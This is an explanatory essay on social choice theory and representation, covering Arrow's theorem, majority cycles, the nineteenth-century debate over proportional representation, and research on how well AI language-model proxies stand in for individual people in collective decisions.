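# Representation and the Choice of Outcome in Collective Decisions

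## Preferences, rules and outcomes: the terms needed

Social choice theory studies how a group of people reaches one decision when its members want different things. It goes back to eighteenth-century France, where the Marquis de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda argued over how to run elections, and it took its modern form around 1950 in the work of the American economist Kenneth Arrow. Any collective decision raises the questions of whose preferences are present in the process and which alternative is chosen. A voter whose party holds seats in parliament may lose every vote there, and a voter with no representative may still get exactly what she wants, but everyday talk about representation tends to confuse the two questions. Keeping them separate requires a few terms, and the mathematics behind those terms is mostly counting.

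### From preferences to an outcome

A collective decision needs a set of individuals and a set of alternatives. The individuals are the people whose wishes count, such as the hundred residents of a village. The alternatives are the options they choose among, such as a library, a park or a car park on the one empty plot. Alternatives exclude one another and can be as detailed as the theorist likes. In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, the 1950 article behind much of the modern subject, Arrow took them to be whole states of society, covering everyone's goods and labour and such collective activities as "the erection of statues to famous men".

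Each individual ranks the alternatives from best to worst, possibly with ties. The ranking must be complete, meaning that for any two alternatives the person either prefers one or is indifferent. It must also be transitive, so someone who prefers the library to the park and the park to the car park must prefer the library to the car park. A ranking doesn't show strength of feeling, so a villager who mildly favours the library may have the same ranking as one who would be heartbroken without it. Arrow left strength out deliberately because he thought it made no sense to measure one person's satisfaction against another's. Amartya Sen and others later put some of that information back. A ranking doesn't show motives either. A villager may put the park first because she would walk there, or because she thinks the poorer children need it.

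A preference profile is a list of everyone's rankings, one for each person. For example, if three villagers are choosing between the library and the park, one possible profile is that persons 1 and 2 prefer the library and person 3 prefers the park. The number of possible profiles grows fast. With three alternatives there are 13 possible rankings, including ties, so three people can produce 13 × 13 × 13 = 2,197 profiles, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014). The outcome is the alternative chosen for everyone, which in the village is either the library or the park.

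A social choice function is a rule that turns a preference profile into an outcome. The best known is plurality rule, under which the alternative with the most first places wins. Grossi (2021), in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*, applied it to a profile just like that of the three villagers, and the alternative with two supporters won. Another function, the dictatorship of person 3, selects the park from the villagers' profile. If several alternatives tie, the group needs a tie-breaker to reach a single outcome. Some functions return a lottery over the alternatives instead of a winner.

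A social choice function is in effect a table with one row for each possible profile and an outcome in each row. Three people who each prefer one of two alternatives, with no indifference, can form eight profiles. If the outcome in each row can be the library, the park or a tie, there are 3⁸ = 6,561 different tables, most of them absurd. The mathematician Kenneth May showed in 1952 that, for two alternatives, majority rule is the only rule that meets a few modest conditions. The rule must treat all voters alike and both alternatives alike, and extra support for an alternative must never hurt it and must break a tie in its favour. To see why in outline, suppose that some rule chose the alternative with one supporter out of three. Because the rule treats voters and alternatives alike, it would have to do so whoever the lone supporter was and whichever alternative they preferred. The library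 would then win with one supporter and lose with two, so extra support would hurt it.

A group may want to know not only which alternative wins but also which comes second, in case the winner proves too expensive. A social welfare function is a rule that turns a preference profile into one ranking of all the alternatives for the group. The following example divides the hundred villagers into groups, using the same numbers as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*.

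| Villagers | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | library | park | car park |
| 33 | park | car park | library |
| 33 | car park | park | library |

Plurality rule, used here to rank the alternatives and not just to pick a winner, puts the library first with 34 first places and ties the park and the car park at 33. Pairwise majority voting compares the alternatives two at a time. The park beats the library by 66 to 34 and the car park by 67 to 33, and the car park beats the library by 66 to 34, so the group's ranking is park, car park, library. Borda's method gives three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third. It produces the same ranking, with 233 points for the park, 199 for the car park and 168 for the library. The villagers' preferences are the same under all three rules, so the library moves from first to last only because the rule changes.

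*Nash without Numbers* (2026), a paper on games in which players only rank the possible results, points out that every social welfare function that yields a ranking also yields a social choice function, since the option ranked first can be taken as the winner. The reverse does not generally hold, because a rule that only names the park as the winner does not rank the library against the car park.

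Both kinds of function start from people's preferences, whereas real procedures start from what people do, such as marking ballots, making speeches, bargaining or staying at home. The decision mechanism is the procedure that turns these actions into an outcome. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, study a mechanism in which three to five people each write an opinion on a question such as whether to adopt a universal basic income. A language model drafts a consensus statement, the participants write criticisms of it, and the model revises it. The revised statement is the outcome. A mechanism implements a social choice function when people's behaviour under it leads to the outcome that the function assigns to their preferences.

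It may fail to, because people do not always act on their true rankings. The encyclopedia's article on social choice gives an example with fifteen voters and four alternatives, where Borda's points now run from four down to one.

| Alternatives in order | Person 1 | Persons 2 to 7 | Persons 8 to 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | y | x | z |
| Second | x | z | x |
| Third | z | w | y |
| Fourth | w | y | w |

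If everyone votes sincerely, z wins with 52 points to 51 for x. Person 1 prefers x to z. By submitting the false ranking x, y, w, z, person 1 raises x to 52 and lowers z to 51, so x wins. The mechanism of collecting ballots and adding up Borda points can therefore produce a different winner from the function that assigns Borda's winner to the true preferences. Other rules can also be manipulated. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if at least three alternatives can win and the rule picks a single winner for every possible profile, some voter will sometimes gain by misreporting, unless one person dictates the result.

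### A majority cycle

Majority rule has the field to itself when there are two alternatives. With three it can break down altogether, as Condorcet found in 1785. Three people rank three alternatives like this:

- Person 1: A, then B, then C
- Person 2: B, then C, then A
- Person 3: C, then A, then B

Now count each pair.

| Pair | In favour of the first | In favour of the second | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
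| A against B | persons 1 and 3 | person 2 | A, 2 to 1 |
| B against C | persons 1 and 2 | person 3 | B, 2 to 1 |
| C against A | persons 2 and 3 | person 1 | C, 2 to 1 |

A group of three people has a majority cycle if two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This can happen even when each person's ranking is consistent, because a different pair makes up each majority. Whichever alternative the group adopts, two of its members prefer the same other alternative.

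The three could still reach a decision by voting in stages, first between two alternatives and then between the winner and the third, but the result would depend on the order. If they begin with A against B, A wins and then loses to C. If they begin with B against C, B wins and then loses to A. If they begin with C against A, C wins and then loses to B. The alternative that enters last always wins, so the person who draws up the agenda in effect picks the outcome. Arrow used this example with disarmament, cold war and hot war as the three alternatives, and noted that deliberative bodies normally do vote in successive pairs. He thought the pattern was visible in recent proposals before the US Congress on federal aid to schools, where the choices were no aid, aid to public schools only, and aid to both public and parochial schools.

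How often cycles occur depends on people's preferences. Three people who rank three alternatives without ties can form 216 profiles, of which 12, or one in eighteen, give a cycle. The three rankings above can be distributed among the three people in six ways, and the rankings that give the opposite cycle can be distributed in another six. If every profile were equally likely, the probability of a cycle would rise with the number of voters and alternatives. But profiles are not equally likely in real electorates, and even small systematic departures from equal likelihood can make cycles much rarer.

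Majority cycles cannot occur when the number of voters is odd and their preferences are single-peaked. Preferences are single-peaked when the alternatives can be placed along one line so that each voter likes them less the further they are from the voter's favourite. In the encyclopedia's article on Arrow's theorem, three bears choose the temperature of their porridge. Papa wants it as hot as possible, Mama wants it as cold as possible, and Baby likes warm best and hot next. Warm beats both hot and cold by two to one. The Scottish economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that in all such cases the middle voter's favourite wins every pairwise contest. The preferences of persons 1, 2 and 3 are not single-peaked, because each alternative is somebody's last choice.

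### Arrow's theorem

One might hope that the fault lies with pairwise majority voting and that a cleverer method would always deliver a proper group ranking. Arrow's approach was to write down what any acceptable social welfare function should do and then ask which functions do it. In the form now standard, the conditions are these:

- The rule works for every possible preference profile (unrestricted domain).
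- What comes out is always a complete and transitive ranking, possibly with ties, and never a cycle (social ordering).
- If every single person strictly prefers one alternative to another, so does the group ranking (the weak Pareto principle).
- The group's ranking of any two alternatives depends only on how the individuals rank those two, whatever they think of the others (independence of irrelevant alternatives).
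- There is no person whose strict preferences always become the group's, whatever everyone else wants (non-dictatorship).

Arrow proved that no social welfare function satisfies all five conditions when there are at least two people and three or more alternatives. In place of the third condition, his 1950 article has two slightly different ones. A rise in an alternative's standing with individuals should never lower it for the group, and no group preference should be fixed in advance regardless of what people want. Respect for unanimous preferences then follows.

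Familiar methods violate different conditions. Pairwise majority voting meets every condition except the second, as the cycle shows. Borda's method always produces a ranking but violates independence. In the fifteen-voter example above, person 1 placed x above z on both lists and nobody else changed anything, yet the group's order of x and z flipped because person 1 had moved y and w. Critics also consider independence the least well justified condition. Arrow defended it with the case of a candidate who dies after the polls close, arguing that the choice among the survivors should not depend on how people ranked the dead candidate. But in that case everyone's preferences stay the same while a candidate drops out, whereas the formal condition compares two profiles in which people's preferences differ. Scholars still disagree over whether the example supports the condition.

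Livson and Prokopenko (2025), in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, proved Arrow's theorem in a form that makes its link to Condorcet's cycle explicit. They showed that any rule satisfying the four conditions other than social ordering produces, for some profile, a cycle through all the alternatives. If a cycle included only three of ten alternatives, a fourth could still beat them all, but when it includes all ten, no alternative can rank first.

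Arrow's theorem is about collective rankings. A group that needs only an outcome can always get one by plurality rule with a coin toss for ties, and the theorem does not rule this out. The nearest counterpart for rules that only pick winners is the result of Gibbard and Satterthwaite. Whether a collective ranking would mean anything is a separate dispute. The theorem also does not address who takes part. It starts from a profile that includes everyone's preferences, which is not available in most large decisions.

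### Four things that represent people

Representation brings absent people's preferences into the process. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin, whose 1967 book *The Concept of Representation* is still the usual starting point, defined "to represent" as to "make present again" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*). In a later lecture, Pitkin described the core of representation as the presence, in some non-literal sense, of somebody or something not literally there. This leaves open what does the representing, and writers on collective decisions use the word "representation" for four different things. The following sections test each on hard cases.

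One kind of representative stands in for a single person. Examples are a friend who holds your proxy at a shareholders' meeting and, in the experiments of Jarrett and colleagues, a language model trained to write the criticism of the draft statement that a particular participant would have written.

An assembly is a small body chosen to deliberate and decide for a larger electorate, such as nine councillors acting for a village of nine hundred. Formal papers usually call it a committee.

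People also say that a ranking represents a group, as in "The village prefers the park to the library." A social welfare function produces claims of this kind from a profile.

Finally, an outcome or set of outcomes can give each group its share. Suppose 30% of villagers want football on the green, 70% want concerts, and there are ten summer evenings to fill. A programme with three evenings of football and seven of music reflects both groups in proportion to their numbers, although no councillor or proxy has spoken for either.

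## A right to be heard and a right to decide

If football supporters get three evenings of football out of ten, they get part of the result, but if they get seats on a village council where the concert-goers always outvote them, they get a say and perhaps nothing more. Nineteenth-century campaigners for electoral reform built a doctrine on this difference, holding that everyone has a right to representation but only the majority has a right to decide. They were attacking a system, common in Europe and the United States, in which the largest group of voters in a district took all the district's seats.

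### Where the two rights came from

John Stuart Mill, in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), agreed that the majority must win when an assembly votes, but argued that the minority should still have members there. He thought people assumed otherwise out of habit, as if the only alternative to giving the smaller number equal power were "blotting out the smaller number altogether". In a truly equal democracy, he wrote, a majority of the electors would always have a majority of the representatives, and a minority of the electors would have a minority of them.

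Mill defended proportional representation mainly on grounds of equality, since people whose votes never produce a member count for less than other people. He also argued that without it a law can pass with the support of only a minority of voters, which should worry someone who cares only about majority rule. Suppose each of 100 districts has 100 voters and elects one member by 51 votes to 49, and the assembly then passes a law by 51 to 49. The members who voted for the law owe their seats to 51 × 51 = 2,601 of the 10,000 voters. The 4,900 who backed losing candidates and the 2,499 whose members voted against the law may all oppose it.

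Ernest Naville, a philosopher and theologian in Geneva, made much the same calculation in 1864. He described it in his part of Hare and Naville's *Conférence internationale pour la représentation proportionnelle* (1885), a set of reports for a congress in Antwerp. An election in Geneva had ended in bloodshed that August. Naville, who was ill, read in a newspaper that only proportional representation was true representation. He calculated that existing laws could let representatives of little more than a quarter of the citizens make decisions, and found this so strange that he wondered whether fever had impaired his reasoning. A talk with a fellow Genevan and then Mill's book persuaded him that it had not.

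Naville usually gets the credit for the movement's formula, that "the right of decision belongs to the majority" and the right of representation to all. *Ernest Naville* (2011), a short note on a website about proportional representation, traces it to his *La patrie et les partis* of 1865. Naville wrote in French that the right of representation *ought* to belong to all ("doit appartenir à tous"), so the first half of his sentence describes how democracies worked and the second half is a demand.

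The French socialist Victor Considerant made essentially the same distinction as Naville nineteen years earlier. He lectured in Geneva in October 1846, days after a revolution there, and wrote a sixteen-page letter to the assembly that was about to draft a new constitution. According to *Autour des conférences de Considerant à Genève* (Vuilleumier, 2008), he blamed the faults of existing elections on a confusion between representative votes, in which the minority has a right to its own members, and deliberative votes, in which it must give way. He wanted voters to group themselves by political programme, with seats for each programme in proportion to its supporters, and then to pick the candidates who would fill them.

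The assembly turned him down. James Fazy, the radical leader who reported on the draft constitution in January 1847, objected that opinions only take precise form when an assembly deliberates, so sorting voters by opinion beforehand assumes what the debate is supposed to produce. He also feared that rich men would create artificial "opinions" to keep themselves in office. The first objection goes deeper, because if it is right, there may be no settled set of views for representatives to bring with them. Vuilleumier adds that the radicals were mostly concerned with drawing districts that would keep them in power. Geneva adopted proportional representation in 1892.

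Historians have tended to treat Mill as the founder of proportional representation and to mention Considerant only in passing. Urdánoz (2009), in *La representación proporcional*, argues that they should reverse this. Mill and his ally Thomas Hare, an English barrister, wanted voters to be able to choose outstanding individuals, and they called their cause "personal representation". Considerant wanted an accurate count of opinions, which is closer to what proportional representation now means. Urdánoz also shows that both camps complained that the existing system violated majority rule, which neither saw itself as opposing.

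Naville went further and made the majority's right depend on everyone's representation. Arsena (2021), in *L'ipotesi di Naville sulla rappresentanza proporzionale*, quotes his claim, from an 1871 book, that majority power is a remedy and not a principle. Citizens almost never all agree, but the state has to act, so they let the majority decide. Choosing delegates, however, doesn't require winners and losers, and a majority that denies others representation has no good claim to their obedience later.

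In an 1897 reply to critics, Naville made an exception for choosing a government, which he held voters should do by majority because a government has to act as one body, whereas a legislature exists to make laws and vote taxes. Arsena points out that in many modern states a single election does both jobs, since the parliament it produces installs or removes the government. Choosing representatives is therefore already part of deciding who rules. Arsena thinks Naville never considered this. That seems a little unfair, since Naville spent pages of the 1885 report on the charge that proportional parliaments could not sustain a ministry. He answered that majority elections in Germany had not produced firm majorities either. This is a fair point against his opponents, but it doesn't restore the clear distinction between the right to be heard and the right to decide.

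### Sixty for, forty against

Suppose a town of 100 voters must decide whether to build a bypass. Sixty are for it and forty are against it. A council of five will decide, and each councillor votes as their supporters wish.

If the town has five wards of 20 voters, with 12 supporters and 8 opponents in each, supporters win every ward and the council is 5 to 0 for the bypass. If instead any 20 voters in the town can join to elect a councillor, the 60 supporters can elect three councillors and the 40 opponents can elect two.

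| Council | Three votes of five needed | Four votes of five needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | adopts | adopts |
| 3 to 2 | adopts | rejects |

Under simple majority, the town gets its bypass whether the forty opponents have no councillors or two. If the 3 to 2 council instead needs four votes to approve the bypass, it rejects it, even though the five councillors and their opinions have not changed.

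The higher threshold lets the forty's two councillors block a measure, which gives the forty part of the right to decide. Mill and Naville never asked for that on their behalf. Unanimity is the extreme case, and Arsena quotes the Italian jurist Gustavo Zagrebelsky, who observes that it puts the majority in the hands of the minority.

The two rights are distinct, but a change in who sits on the council can still change what it does, which is why the bottom-right and top-right cells differ. This can happen under simple majority too. If the wards are redrawn so that opponents lead by 11 to 9 in three of them, the other two contain 33 supporters and 7 opponents. The council then votes 3 to 2 against a bypass that sixty of the hundred want. Naville knew of a real case. Before 1846 the city of Geneva voted in four districts, and a minority of its voters won a large majority of the seats.

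Naville's favourite evidence came from 1878. One party had won all three of the canton's districts, although the two parties were commonly known to be about equal in strength. The council passed an important measure by a single vote and had to put it to a referendum, where citizens rejected it by 8,758 votes to 2,593. The 77% against was close to the 74% that could oppose a law in the example of the 100 districts. Naville admitted that this was his most striking case, so it shows that such a result was possible but not how common it was. His 1885 report also says that Swiss referendums very often went against the elected councils, but it gives no count. The 1878 vote makes it hard to separate the two rights strictly. If the other half of the voters had been represented, the measure would probably have failed in the council, so hearing the minority would have changed the decision.

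### Who is present and what they do

The bypass example assumed that councillors vote as their supporters wish. Whether they should, and whether they represent anyone if they don't, depends on what "represent" means. Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967) distinguishes several senses of the word, and the 5 to 0 council shows how much they differ.

| Sense | What makes someone a representative | Does the 5 to 0 council represent the forty? |
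|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | People gave this person the right to act for them | Yes, if taking part in an election authorises whoever wins it |
| Accountability | This person must answer to them afterwards | Formally, but in each ward they are too few to remove the councillor |
| Resemblance | This person is like them in opinion, class, sex or some other respect | Not in opinion on the bypass |
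| Symbol | They accept this person as standing for them, as subjects may accept a monarch | Only if they feel that it does |
| Acting for | This person promotes their interests and responds to their wishes | Possibly, if some councillor looks after them |

Three senses of representation concern who is present. Authorisation is about how the person came to hold the place, resemblance is about what the person is like, and symbol is about how others regard the person. Accountability is about how someone can lose the place. It concerns past conduct but on its own provides no standard for judging it, and Pitkin complained that neither authorisation nor accountability guides a representative's actions in office. Acting for someone is the only sense that is about what the representative does.

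The reformers mixed these senses freely. Naville compared an assembly to a map that must show every feature of the country in proportion, and a Genevan deputy who shared Considerant's views wanted the assembly to be a daguerreotype (an early photograph) of the nation. Both comparisons rest on resemblance. Mill relied more on authorisation, in a stricter form than the one in the table. Later in the same chapter, *Of True and False Democracy*, he praised Hare's plan because no elector would any longer be "nominally represented by some one whom he had not chosen".

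Even when representing people means acting for them, it does not require getting the outcome they want. The two opponents on the 3 to 2 council can study the plans, argue well against them, vote no and still lose. They will have done everything that acting for the forty requires, just as a lawyer can represent a client properly and lose the case.

An older dispute concerns how closely a representative should follow the represented. A delegate votes as the constituents instruct, while a trustee votes according to his or her own judgement of what is good for them or for the country. Edmund Burke gave the classic statement of the trustee's position in 1774, when he told the electors of Bristol that a member of parliament owes them his judgement and betrays them if he gives it up to their opinion. Burke was still accountable to the voters, and abandoned the contest for that seat six years later,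 when he had no hope of winning it. Pitkin took a position between the two models, arguing that representatives need some independence to have anything to do, but that one who is constantly at odds with the wishes of the represented needs a good explanation of how this serves their interests.

Both models describe what representatives do, and the choice between them can change outcomes without changing who holds the seats. If the members of the 3 to 2 council are delegates, the bypass passes. If they are trustees, one of the three supporters may be convinced by the opponents and switch, and the bypass then fails although sixty people still want it. Mill's and Naville's arithmetic about majorities therefore works only if members vote as their electors would. Yet Mill's camp, as Urdánoz describes it, wanted members who thought independently. In a system that gives parties their exact share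 of seats, a member who changes party alters the voters' representation, but a voter who chose an individual for her judgement may have no complaint. Urdánoz traces present-day disputes over laws against party-switching to this old confusion.

### Whether a voice without effect is worth having

Someone on the losing side may object that a right to be heard is worth little if it never changes a decision. Under simple majority the forty get a bypass whether they have two councillors or none. If every later vote goes the same way, their councillors can make speeches but change nothing. Naville's own complaint was that excluded citizens had no influence, direct or indirect, on public business for the whole life of a legislature, and members who lose every vote would seem to give those citizens no more.

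People who have a voice but no vote often share this view. The District of Columbia's delegate to the US House of Representatives may speak, introduce bills and vote in committee, but may not vote on the final passage of a law. The city's number plates carry a protest against taxation without representation. "A right to be heard" is therefore too weak a name for what Mill and Naville wanted, which was members with full and equal votes. Such members will lose when they are in the minority, but they need not be in the minority on every question.

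That leaves the case in which they do always lose. One reply is that a member can affect a decision without winning the vote. On the 5 to 0 council, nobody has to answer the case against the bypass. On the 3 to 2 council, two people can point out that the route floods and propose another one. If the council accepts the new route, the bypass goes ahead in a form the forty dislike less, which a table with only "adopts" and "rejects" cannot show. Considerant similarly thought that in an assembly where the various opinions met face to face, majorities would learn to take account of minorities and not crush them.

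This reply holds only if members can change their minds. Naville conceded that debate is an empty show when the votes are fixed beforehand, and complained that members of the French Chamber of Deputies had listened with scandalous impatience to arguments from the other side, more than once when the subject was proportional representation. By his account, a leading French newspaper had argued that an assembly is there to keep a government in office and that its members should arrive with their opinions already formed. If an assembly works that way, the objection is right about its debates.

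Scrutiny depends less on persuasion. Two council members who oppose the bypass can ask what it will cost, read the contracts and tell the town what they find. A majority that expects this may drop its worst proposals before they come to a vote, so the minority can have an effect that voting records don't show. Naville argued similarly that a government watched by every group of citizens would have to be prudent. He gave no evidence from places that had made the change, and his prediction would be hard to test even now because proposals that are never made leave little trace.

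Representation may also affect whether the losers accept the result. The sociologist Georg Simmel asked why an outvoted minority submits when nobody forces it to, and, according to *The Conditions for Majoritarian Obligation* (2015), found the reason in an "inner right" of the majority that goes beyond its greater number of votes. Naville thought this right depends on the minority having had representatives. He pointed to Geneva in 1864, where a party with about half the votes had no seats, and to the canton of Ticino, where an insurrection in 1890 brought in federal troops and the rebels blamed the electoral system. Ticino adopted proportional representation a few months later. These cases support him less than they seem to, because a party with half the votes and no seats has lost its chance of governing as well as its voice, and the anger may have been about losing the chance to govern.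 Neither case involves a small group that has seats and always loses, which is the situation the objection describes.

The last reply is that the minority may win later votes. Democracy Web, an educational site on democratic institutions, says that a minority must have the right to seek more support so that it can become the majority. In the town, opponents of the bypass need to win over eleven of the sixty to have 51 votes. Having councillors who can speak in public, build a record and show they are fit to govern makes that easier, so opponents who lose a vote today may win one in four years. This reply holds as long as some of the sixty might change their minds. It fails for a persistent minority, whose opponents stay together on nearly every issue. Such a group would need a share of the decisions themselves, which neither Mill nor Naville offered.

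## When a stand-in represents one person

The simplest case in which to ask what a representative has to do is a stand-in for one person, because she doesn't face disagreement among the people she represents, as a councillor with twenty voters might. Suppose you can't attend a shareholders' meeting and a friend goes as your proxy. Afterwards you might ask whether she behaved as you would have, or whether the meeting ended as it would have if you had been there. Jarrett and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned both questions into definitions in February 2025. Like Pitkin, they take representation to mean making an absent person present, in their case through a proxy who takes part in the decision, and they then ask what makes a proxy good.

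### Copying a person and matching the result

In their model a decision unfolds in steps. At each step every participant sees the situation, meaning everything that has happened so far, and acts by speaking, writing or voting. The mechanism turns those actions into the next situation. The last situation is the outcome, and each participant gets a payoff from it, a number for how much that person likes it. A stand-in can match the person it replaces in three ways:

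- Same behaviour: in every possible situation, the stand-in is as likely as the person to take any given action.
- Same effect at each step: however one chooses to score situations and actions, the average score one step later is the same with the stand-in as with the person.
- Same expected payoffs: when the process runs from beginning to end, the average payoffs are the same with the stand-in as with the person.

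Outcome equivalence means that expected payoffs match. Both this test and the step-by-step test are defined relative to a class of mechanisms, and the stand-in must pass under every mechanism in the class.

Jarrett and colleagues argue that requiring a stand-in to copy a person's behaviour is both too strong and too weak. It is too strong because much of what people do makes no difference. If you sometimes vote by saying "aye" and sometimes by saying "yes", and the secretary records both as a vote in favour, a friend who always says "aye" serves you perfectly well without copying you exactly. It is too weak because small errors build up as other people react to them. A friend who makes your choice 95% of the time at each of ten steps has only about a 60% chance of matching you at all ten (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.6), and an early departure can change every situation that follows. This second objection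 applies only to near-copies, since an exact copy would make no errors, but training only ever produces near-copies.

An exact copy always passes the step-by-step test, and a stand-in that passes the step-by-step test is always outcome equivalent. The second claim holds because if swapping in your friend leaves every average unchanged over one step, it does so over the last step of the meeting, then over the last two, and so on back to the beginning. But an outcome-equivalent stand-in can fail the step-by-step test. If we score one point whenever somebody says "yes", the friend who always says "aye" gets a different average from you, so she fails although the minutes and the decision are the same. Jarrett and colleagues prove that some stand-ins will be outcome equivalent but fail the step-by-step test whenever payoffs don't depend on some part of what people do. If the class contains every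 conceivable mechanism, only exact copies pass the step-by-step test. Jarrett and colleagues therefore take outcome equivalence as the better definition of representation.

They measure how far a stand-in falls short by looking at the worst case. In its simplest form the measure is:

*the largest gap, over all mechanisms and payoff functions in the class, between your average payoff if you take part and your average payoff if the stand-in does*

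They call this number "representativity", although a higher number means a worse representative.

### A proxy who votes against you

You and two neighbours vote on whether to build a library or leave a plot empty. All three of you want the library, but you are away and your proxy votes against it. The library still wins, by two to one instead of three to nothing, and you are as well off as if you had voted yourself. Under majority rule, this proxy is outcome equivalent to you. It would also be outcome equivalent if the other two had opposed the library, which would then have lost however your proxy voted. Whenever your vote isn't decisive, your proxy can vote either way without changing the outcome.

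Other rules expose the proxy. In the table, your payoff is 1 if the library goes up and 0 if it doesn't.

| Rule | With your own vote | With the proxy's vote | Gap in your average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | library | library | 0 |
| Unanimity needed to build | library | empty plot | 1 |
| One ballot drawn at random decides | library | library two times in three | 1/3 |

Because the measure takes the worst case, this proxy gets the worst possible score if the class includes unanimity, so the definition handles the example when the class is wide enough. But a wider range of rules still misses the harm the proxy can do under majority rule itself. There, a contrary vote does harm when the other two neighbours disagree with each other, but Jarrett and colleagues' definition varies only the mechanism and keeps everyone else's behaviour as it actually is. To capture this harm, one would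 have to vary the neighbours' votes as well, or add a mechanism that sometimes loses one of their ballots and leaves the plot empty after a tie.

The class of mechanisms can also be too wide. If it includes one that builds the library only when your vote is the word "yes", a harmless friend who says "aye" fails the test. Outcome equivalence then requires copying again. Somebody has to decide which rules count, and the mathematics doesn't determine it. The sensible choice seems to be the rules and majorities a proxy is likely to vote under, which could be quite varied for a friend who votes your shares for years.

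Even then, equal results may not be enough. If a lawyer ignores her client's instructions and admits a charge before a jury that was certain to convict, the client is no worse off, but hardly anyone would say she represented him. Outcome equivalence measures how much worse off a substitution leaves you, and a substitute can work against you without leaving you any worse off.

Something similar can happen in large elections. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025) used more than 50,000 AI "voting personas" to estimate how abstainers would have voted in 363 scenarios drawn from national elections and from participatory budgeting, where residents vote on how to spend public money. Under voting methods designed to share results out more fairly, inaccurate estimates did not significantly change the results. The paper presents this as a safeguard against biased AI,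 and it is one for a city that wants a reliable result. But a single abstainer cannot tell from the result whether her persona voted as she would have.

### The consensus experiment

Jarrett and colleagues tested their definition on the consensus-writing procedure described earlier, in which a language model drafts a joint statement for three to five people and revises it after reading their critiques. They used 1,662 rounds of the procedure, with 2,290 participants in the United Kingdom, on questions such as whether to tax wealth above £10 million. The stand-ins took over only the critiques. They trained two versions of Chinchilla, a language model from 2022, to reproduce the critique a particular person had written. One had 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the other 30 billion. Both are tiny by the standards of late 2026.

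Each stand-in received the question, the draft statement, the person's opinion and what that person had written about up to three other questions. Those earlier writings helped far more than facts such as age, region and income. The researchers kept 330 rounds, involving 462 people, out of the training and used them to test the stand-ins.

One participant approved of a wealth tax but warned that too severe a tax would drive the wealthy abroad. The trained 30-billion model's critique agreed with the draft and gave the same warning. The trained 1-billion model's critique also agreed with the draft and praised its grasp of nuance, but left out the warning.

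The researchers then replaced either one person's critique or everyone's, let the mediator revise the draft, and compared the new statement with the one based on the real critiques. A 1-billion-parameter model estimated how much each replaced participant would agree with each statement, and this estimate served as the payoff. A much larger model, PaLM 2, also judged the two statements against each other.

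By the payoff measure, untrained stand-ins made the result significantly worse whether they replaced one critique or all of them, while trained stand-ins reduced participants' payoffs little or not at all. By the larger model's judgements, however, every kind of stand-in led to statements about equally close to the original when one critique was replaced. Even the untrained 1-billion model fell only 13% short of the best possible score. When stand-ins wrote all the critiques, that model's shortfall grew to 30%, and the trained 30-billion model did notably better than the others.

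The participants' payoffs are a small model's guesses about what they would have thought of statements they never saw. Jarrett and colleagues acknowledge that any notion of a representative is best grounded in the endorsement of the people represented. They also say they built these stand-ins to simulate decision procedures before real use, not to replace people in making decisions.

They observed the mediator disregarding critiques that were out of line with the rest, and suggest that this is why the 13% gap is small. If so, the experiment with one replaced critique works like the three neighbours' vote. A poor stand-in does little harm when the other critiques are real and the mediator follows them. Replacing every critique removes that protection, and the gap more than doubles.

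The finding matters most to someone with an unusual objection. If the mediator would have ignored her critique, a stand-in that omits her objection is still outcome equivalent to her. The test compares the outcomes that a given procedure produces with her and with her stand-in, so the stand-in gets a perfect score when neither affects the outcome.

### Later tests of AI stand-ins

Researchers proposed automatic proxies before they could build them. Grandi (2018), in *Agent-Mediated Social Choice*, imagined a "voting avatar" for every citizen that would learn from her emails, conversations and past votes, then vote for her. The aim was to raise low turnout. Only 8% of Madrid's citizens took part when the city let them vote directly on the renovation of one of its main squares.

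The first serious attempts came with language models. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) reprints a 2024 study of volunteers who had chosen between pairs of policies during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. The 67 policies came from the programmes of the two main candidates. Trained models predicted unseen choices more accurately than the simple rule that everyone always backs the policies of the candidate on their own side of politics. This rule is easy to beat, since most people disagree with their own side about something.

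Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, set a higher standard. They measured how well a model predicted each person's departure from the average human answer to a survey question. Across four datasets, the predictions explained between 1.8% and 10.8% of the variation in these departures. In all four, predicting the average answer for everybody was more accurate than using the model. People's own inconsistency accounts for only part of the failure. When the same people answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart, 61% of the variation was stable, and the model missed most of that. Two models that other researchers had trained further on people's answers captured less of what was particular to each person than the versions without that training. The models did much better on questions about support for policies than on other subjects, though still poorly, and newer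 ones such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better than GPT-4.1. All of these models are less capable than those of late 2026, so the figures may understate what a proxy could now do.

A proxy that gives the average answer is a bad copy of almost everyone, but it can still preserve the collective outcome. For example, a hundred villagers might each name a sum for the library, with the village spending the average. If proxies that name this average replace all the villagers, the budget stays the same, even though the proxies don't convey the villagers' own views. If the village spent the median sum instead, the replacement would usually change the budget.

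Simulating discussion adds further errors. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) reports a test against a 2017 South Korean poll in which a panel of citizens studied and debated whether to finish two nuclear reactors. The researchers built 498 agents per model from the panel members' first survey answers. The agents did not reproduce the panel's opening opinions or how those opinions changed.

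*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) describes a second test, which used a logic puzzle. Researchers gave each agent the answer that a real participant had given before a group discussion, then let the agents talk. The agent groups reached full agreement far more often than the human groups, 24% of which did so. Counting only the people who took part in the discussion raises the human figure to between 52% and 57%, which narrows the gap. A group made up entirely of proxies might still report a consensus that the people they represent would not have reached.

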